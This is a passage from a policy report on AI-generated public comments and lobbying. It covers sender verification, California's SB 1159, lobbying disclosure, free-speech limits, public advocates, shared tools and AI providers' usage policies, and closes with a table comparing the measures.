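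ACUS adopted the recommendation 17 months before ChatGPT appeared, and parts of the advice are now outdated. Software that finds duplicates can miss reworded letters, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* of a discussion on technology and participation warns. AI systems can now solve many of the puzzles that websites use to block bots. Labelling depends on recognising machine-written text, which the judges in Weiss's experiment could not do. The advice on false names remains more useful because it applies however the forger wrote the text.

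On 26 October 2026, ACUS reopened the subject by requesting comments on how agencies process public comments (Federal Register document 2026-21742). The deadline is 28 December (PolicyRisk, *ACUS Assembly to Debate Four New Recommendations*, 2026). The project also covers agencies' use of contractors and how they buy and use AI tools (Notice & Comment, *ACUS Update*, 2026). ACUS will pay its consultants no more than $25,000 in total, which would buy 50 hours from the $500-an-hour consultant in the earlier cost estimate. Its full membership will not meet on the project until December 2027 or June 2028, and until then agencies have only the 2021 advice.

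#### Checking who sent a comment

Checking names after the fact is slow. In Ohio, reporters tried to verify 34 suspicious comments against a proposed solar farm and could confirm only one name, according to Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026). One failed search doesn't prove a person is invented, but 33 are hard to explain innocently. The Ohio Power Siting Board later refused the 94-megawatt project a permit although it otherwise met all legal requirements, according to Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*. Ohio defers to local governments on renewable energy, so the board might have refused the permit even without the suspicious comments. In August 2026, advocates in Ohio were still proposing remedies, according to SEJ, while California was about to pass a law.

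Confirming the sender at filing costs much less. The British Parliament's petitions website emails each signer a link and counts the signature only after the signer clicks it. This does not stop all fraud. In 2016 staff removed about 77,000 fraudulent signatures from a petition for a second referendum on EU membership, which eventually drew more than four million signatures. A sponsor's agents can also open thousands of mailboxes and click every link. But confirmation would have stopped the simplest forgery, in which a campaign uses a real voter's address without asking, because the voter would have received the email.

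An agency that asks people to confirm their emails would lose fewer genuine senders if the request arrived while they were still at the screen. When the South Coast air district wrote to 172 people, two confirmed their emails. If the same share of all senders had confirmed and the district had counted only confirmed emails, about 230 of the 20,000 would have remained, though some people who ignored the district had surely sent theirs.

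An agency could ask commenters for an identity document. If a commercial check cost $1.50, checking all 1.52 million comments that agencies publish on Regulations.gov in an average year would cost about $2.3 million, which the federal government could afford. The larger problem is that the requirement would keep some people from commenting. Marcum and Paine mention a Census Bureau proposal that would leave undocumented immigrants out of the population totals used to divide seats in Congress, and few of them would show the government an identity document in order to object. An employee of an AI developer who wanted to contradict the company's filing would also have to choose between identifying themselves and staying silent. The check also wouldn't stop a rich sponsor from paying real people to sign comments.

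A workable compromise is to accept anonymous comments, mark which senders have confirmed, and consider the arguments in all of them. Federal agencies may not count heads anyway, but elected boards would at least know how many of their 20,000 emails came from confirmed senders. Regulations.gov has not adopted this compromise. The comment counter repair that Marcum and Haddad documented stopped people from inflating the total but added no check on who is writing.

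#### California's SB 1159

California has the first broad state law on the subject. Governor Newsom signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), and it should take effect on 1 January, as most California statutes do. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 38 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 0, and that the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37 to 0.

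The law amends seven sets of rules, including those on state rulemaking, open meetings, public records and environmental review, so that terms such as "person" and "member of the public" do not include AI systems. People may still use AI to take part if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. California's older law on bots covered only attempts to sell something or to influence a vote in an election.

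Its sponsor, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, was concerned about small cities. At a hearing recorded by CalMatters, he described a city of under 10,000 people that receives as many as 50,000 comments two days before a meeting. Even at ten seconds each, 30,000 comments would take 83 hours to read.

The law would probably do little in the cases that inspired it. The ban on impersonation applies only to AI, and CiviClick denies using AI in the South Coast campaign. If that is true, the ban doesn't cover any forged emails. The section also includes no penalty. Agencies may use verification tools to look for AI, but *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes tools that detect AI-generated audio, images and video. These could help identify a fake speaker on a video call, but not an AI-written email. The staff also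 wrote that no agency treated AI as a person at the time, so the bill's effect was unclear.

Companies lose almost nothing under these laws. A corporation still counts as a "person" and can file fifty expert comments drafted by agents as its own. Bots are cheap, at $670 for 20,000 comments, though Senator Christopher Cabaldon's office presented the bill as a defence against interest groups with "expensive bot armies". The wealthiest sponsors also have the least need for bots.

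People who file often for good reasons might lose out. The First Amendment Coalition, which defends public access to government, feared that an agency could declare a requester to be an AI and ignore the request. It gave the example of a reporter or researcher who uses AI to send the same records request to many agencies. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, objected that officials would have no clear criteria and that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias. The committee responded by adding the protection for people who use AI themselves, but nobody has defined ordinary volume. For example, a request to each of the state's 58 counties is ordinary for a reporter but unusual for anybody else.

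#### Sponsors and arguments

None of these checks shows who paid. Outside groups that file briefs in the US Supreme Court must state whether a party's lawyers wrote any of the brief and who else gave money to prepare it. An agency could ask the same two questions on its comment form at almost no cost. The answers would have exposed a client who paid for a mass campaign, if the signers knew who it was. They would not expose a company that gives a nonprofit a general grant, the pattern Bertrand and colleagues found, because the money is not for any particular comment.

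Federal agencies already weigh the arguments in comments instead of counting the comments, which favours whoever can produce the most distinct objections. Limiting the length of comments would help more. The Federal Communications Commission asks for a summary with any filing longer than ten pages, and federal appeals courts generally limit a main brief to 13,000 words. Agencies could require commenters to state each change they want, with the main reasons, in a few pages, and treat anything beyond that as supporting evidence. This would build on the courts' view that agencies may ignore points buried in a filing. Small groups would lose little, since their comments are usually short, but a large company could still spread its objections among subsidiaries and trade associations.

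### Disclosing agents, money and contacts

The Lobbying Disclosure Act leaves out most written comments and does not require software spending to be reported separately. Congress could fix both gaps by requiring quarterly reports to include the cost of preparing comments on rules and the cost of AI used in any lobbying. AI developers would have to value their own models at the price they charge customers. Otherwise, they could report AI costs close to zero.

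Even then the amounts would be small, since 500 letters cost $750 in model use in the earlier estimate. The registration rules leave a larger gap. The policy manager in the earlier example lobbies for 60 hours a quarter, which is below the 20 per cent time test. If Congress dropped that test, the company could still avoid registering, because organisations that spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on their own lobbying are also exempt. At $100 an hour, the manager's time and the 500 letters come to $6,750.

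A test based on the number of messages would work better, because agents lower the cost of each message without reducing the number sent. Congress could require registration from any organisation that sends officials more than, say, 100 lobbying messages in a quarter. A sponsor could avoid the rule only by dividing its messages among affiliates or by sending fewer, and sending fewer would at least reduce the load on officials. The rule would also cover a small charity with an active email list unless Congress exempted volunteers and people who write for themselves.

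The public would learn very little from reports of whether a company used AI, since congressional aides, lobbyists and ordinary commenters all use it. Reports of how many messages the company's agents sent, and how many of those a person read first, would be more useful, but nobody outside the company could check the second number. A duty to keep the agents' instructions for several years would be easier to enforce, and an investigator with a subpoena could then learn what the company was trying to achieve. Companies would object that the instructions reveal legal strategy, which would be true in some cases.

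Agencies should also disclose their own use of AI. Public Citizen cites ACUS advice that agencies might prioritise transparency to make their AI systems legitimate and open to outside review. Disclosure would help commenters, who can put their main objection on the first page if they know that software will summarise the docket.

#### Logs of contacts in Europe and North America

Other jurisdictions record contacts between lobbyists and officials. The European Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, and in 2025 it extended this to all of its roughly 1,500 managers. Canada requires lobbyists to report the date and subject of each conversation they arrange with a senior official. In the United States, the FCC requires people who meet its staff about a pending rule to put a summary in the docket, and the White House office that reviews rules lists its meetings. ACUS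 (2024) includes a 2014 recommendation on private contacts during rulemaking among its advice on public participation.

These logs mostly cover meetings and calls, so an agent that sends a tailored email to every member of a committee would leave no entry in the Commission's log or in Canada's. The European Parliament's rule fits agentic lobbying better. The member who drafts Parliament's position on a law must attach a list of the organisations that gave input, which can include one that only sent text. In an American legislature, a similar list would address Priestley's worry about an AI-written amendment that a lobbyist hands straight to a committee chair. The lobbyist could still pass the text through a friendly member or a local business, and the list would then show the wrong name.

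#### Limits set by free speech

The US Constitution protects speech and the right to petition the government, which limits how far Congress can copy European practice. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying disclosure law, but only after interpreting it narrowly to cover direct communication with Congress. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), it ruled that antitrust law did not apply to a deceptive lobbying campaign that railroads had run against truckers through groups that looked independent.

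A ban on automated petitions would therefore be very hard to defend, while a duty to name a paying sponsor would be easier to defend. The greater obstacle to such a duty has been political. In January 2007 the Senate voted 55 to 43 to remove a clause from an ethics bill that would have made firms report paid campaigns to get the public to contact Congress. Opponents said it would burden grassroots groups. Washington State has had a similar reporting rule since the 1970s, but union leaders' names still appeared on submissions against the income tax in 2026.

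In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that officials have no constitutional duty to listen or respond. Congress could therefore relax agencies' statutory duty to answer comments when a filing is very long.

### Building capacity in agencies and small groups

Disclosure reveals an imbalance in advocacy but does not reduce it. Agencies can narrow the imbalance without restricting anyone's advocacy by hiring specialists who can judge a company's technical claims without relying on that company. Ten specialists at a full cost of $250,000 each would come to $2.5 million a year, about 4 per cent of what the six largest AI and chip companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

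Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, employs researchers who test advanced models, sometimes before release. Regulators and ministers can then compare a developer's claims about its model with the government's own test results. The institute depends largely on companies for early access, so a developer could respond to unwelcome findings by offering less. Companies can also hire away its staff, and governments can close such bodies, as the US Congress did with its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

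#### Paid advocates for the public

Some governments fund advocates to argue against industry positions. The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel represents households in disputes over electricity, gas, telephone and water services. Its *State and Federal Filings* lists appearances before the state utility commission, federal agencies, the courts and the legislature. An office like this can spread the cost of learning the procedure over many cases, as large companies do.

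Ohio also shows that a well-connected opponent can defeat an advocate. The legislature cut the office's budget by about half in 2011. In 2019, after a utility had secretly put about $60 million into a scheme to benefit the House speaker, the legislature passed a law over the office's objections that made customers subsidise two nuclear plants. A jury convicted the speaker in 2023. Better filings could not have outweighed the utility's money, but the office's objections put the customers' case on the record.

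Other governments fund outside groups instead. California's utility commission makes utilities pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. The payment comes afterwards, so a group has to find the money first. The European Union helps to fund ANEC, which represents consumers in the bodies that write technical standards. This is the closest existing model for AI rules because the AI Act leaves so much to those bodies, but ANEC has no vote in them.

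No US federal office has the job of representing the public on AI rules, but the SBA Office of Advocacy, which Congress funds to represent small businesses, is a precedent for one. A company that couldn't block such an office could try to influence who runs it. The office might also promote one view of the public interest and crowd out others, because people worried about catastrophic accidents and people worried about biased hiring software have different priorities.

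#### Shared tools

Free tools help most when they save a small group from learning the system. Mirrulations and Spicy Regs, two open-source projects, copy the data on Regulations.gov so that anyone can search it in bulk. Marcum and Paine used them, with help from Claude, to build a public dashboard of comment numbers. But 129 agencies do not use Regulations.gov, and the FCC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve run their own systems, so a charity that follows AI policy still has to watch several places.

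The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes a different kind of tool that would push commenters to support their preferences with their own knowledge and experience. This addresses the right weakness, since the AI-written comments in Spangher and colleagues' test improved more with facts than with instructions. A shared library of incident reports, cost figures and past agency decisions would probably help small groups more than another letter-writing program.

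Money for reviewers would also help. At the earlier estimate of $1,025 per checked AI draft, a $1 million annual fund would pay for about 975 comments. No measured results yet show that such tools or funds change rules. Companies can use free tools too, so a shared tool narrows the gap only where it gives other groups something companies already have. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards a People-centered Regulatory Democracy* (2026) argues for a wider reform programme that accounts for differences in power, and tools alone would not amount to such a programme.

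### What AI providers allow

An agency may receive 20,000 different letters against a rule, while the company whose model wrote them may see that one account requested them all. AI providers are therefore well placed to stop false grassroots campaigns. Their terms are consistent on forgery but differ on lobbying.

OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit impersonation, political campaigning and lobbying, but do not define the last two. Read literally, the ban on lobbying would stop a charity from asking ChatGPT for help with a letter to a senator about AI safety. Politico's source described outside groups using ChatGPT to write bills, so OpenAI either reads the ban narrowly or seldom enforces it against such use. Anthropic had a broad ban on lobbying content until September 2025, when it narrowed its restrictions to uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or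 target voters. A firm may therefore use Claude to write honest letters to officials, as MyCapitol.ai's customers do. Google's December 2024 policy does not mention lobbying, but it prohibits deceptive impersonation and deceptive claims about government or democratic processes.

Providers enforce these rules by running automated checks and closing accounts. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, a presidential candidate. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a customer had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media. Outsiders could see those chatbots and accounts, which made them easier to investigate than private emails to an air board. A provider also can't tell whether the people named in a batch of letters agreed to send them.

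A sponsor with technical staff can avoid AI providers' rules completely by running an open model on its own computers. Large customers can also negotiate terms under which the provider keeps no record of their requests. Enforcement will therefore fall most heavily on people who use an ordinary chatbot. A broad ban on using AI for lobbying would take away a small group's best tool while barely affecting a large company. Anthropic's narrower rule is better for that reason, though it also suits a company that sells its model to advocacy firms.

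AI providers have a stake in how AI is regulated, and their usage policies bind their customers but not themselves. OpenAI's lobbyists can use its models to fight a state AI bill, while a group that used them to support the bill would break OpenAI's terms. A provider could also enforce its rules more strictly against its critics. Nobody has published evidence that one has, but outsiders would struggle to notice because providers don't publish the reasons for most account closures.

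Researchers could cheaply test whether AI companies' models favour one side by asking each model for 200 letters to legislators, half supporting stricter duties on AI developers and half opposing them, and comparing the refusals and the quality of the drafts. Checking account closures for bias would require an outside auditor with access to the records. Providers could also commit to publishing how many AI-written filings they send to governments, which none of the disclosure laws described above requires.

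The table sets each measure against the link it acts on in the chain from money to rules.

| Measure | Link in the chain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation of senders | What officials receive | Mailboxes that agents open themselves |
| Identity documents | What officials receive | Real people paid to sign; frightened commenters stay away |
| Ban on AI impersonation (SB 1159) | What officials receive | Forgery without AI; companies' own filings |
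| Naming the sponsor of a comment | Spending | General grants to allied groups |
| Weighing arguments, with short summaries | How agencies read | Objections spread among affiliates |
| Reporting software and comments under the LDA | Spending | Work that costs almost nothing |
| Registration based on number of messages | Agents' work | Messages divided among affiliates |
| Logs of contacts | Access to officials | Most emails |
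| List of who supplied text | Text of the rules | Text passed through an ally |
| Agency technical staff | How agencies read | Test results that companies withhold |
| Paid public advocates | Spending, by matching it | Budget cuts; private influence |
| Shared tools and evidence | Agents' work | Companies' private data and contacts |
| AI providers' usage policies | Agents' work | Downloaded models; the providers' own lobbying |
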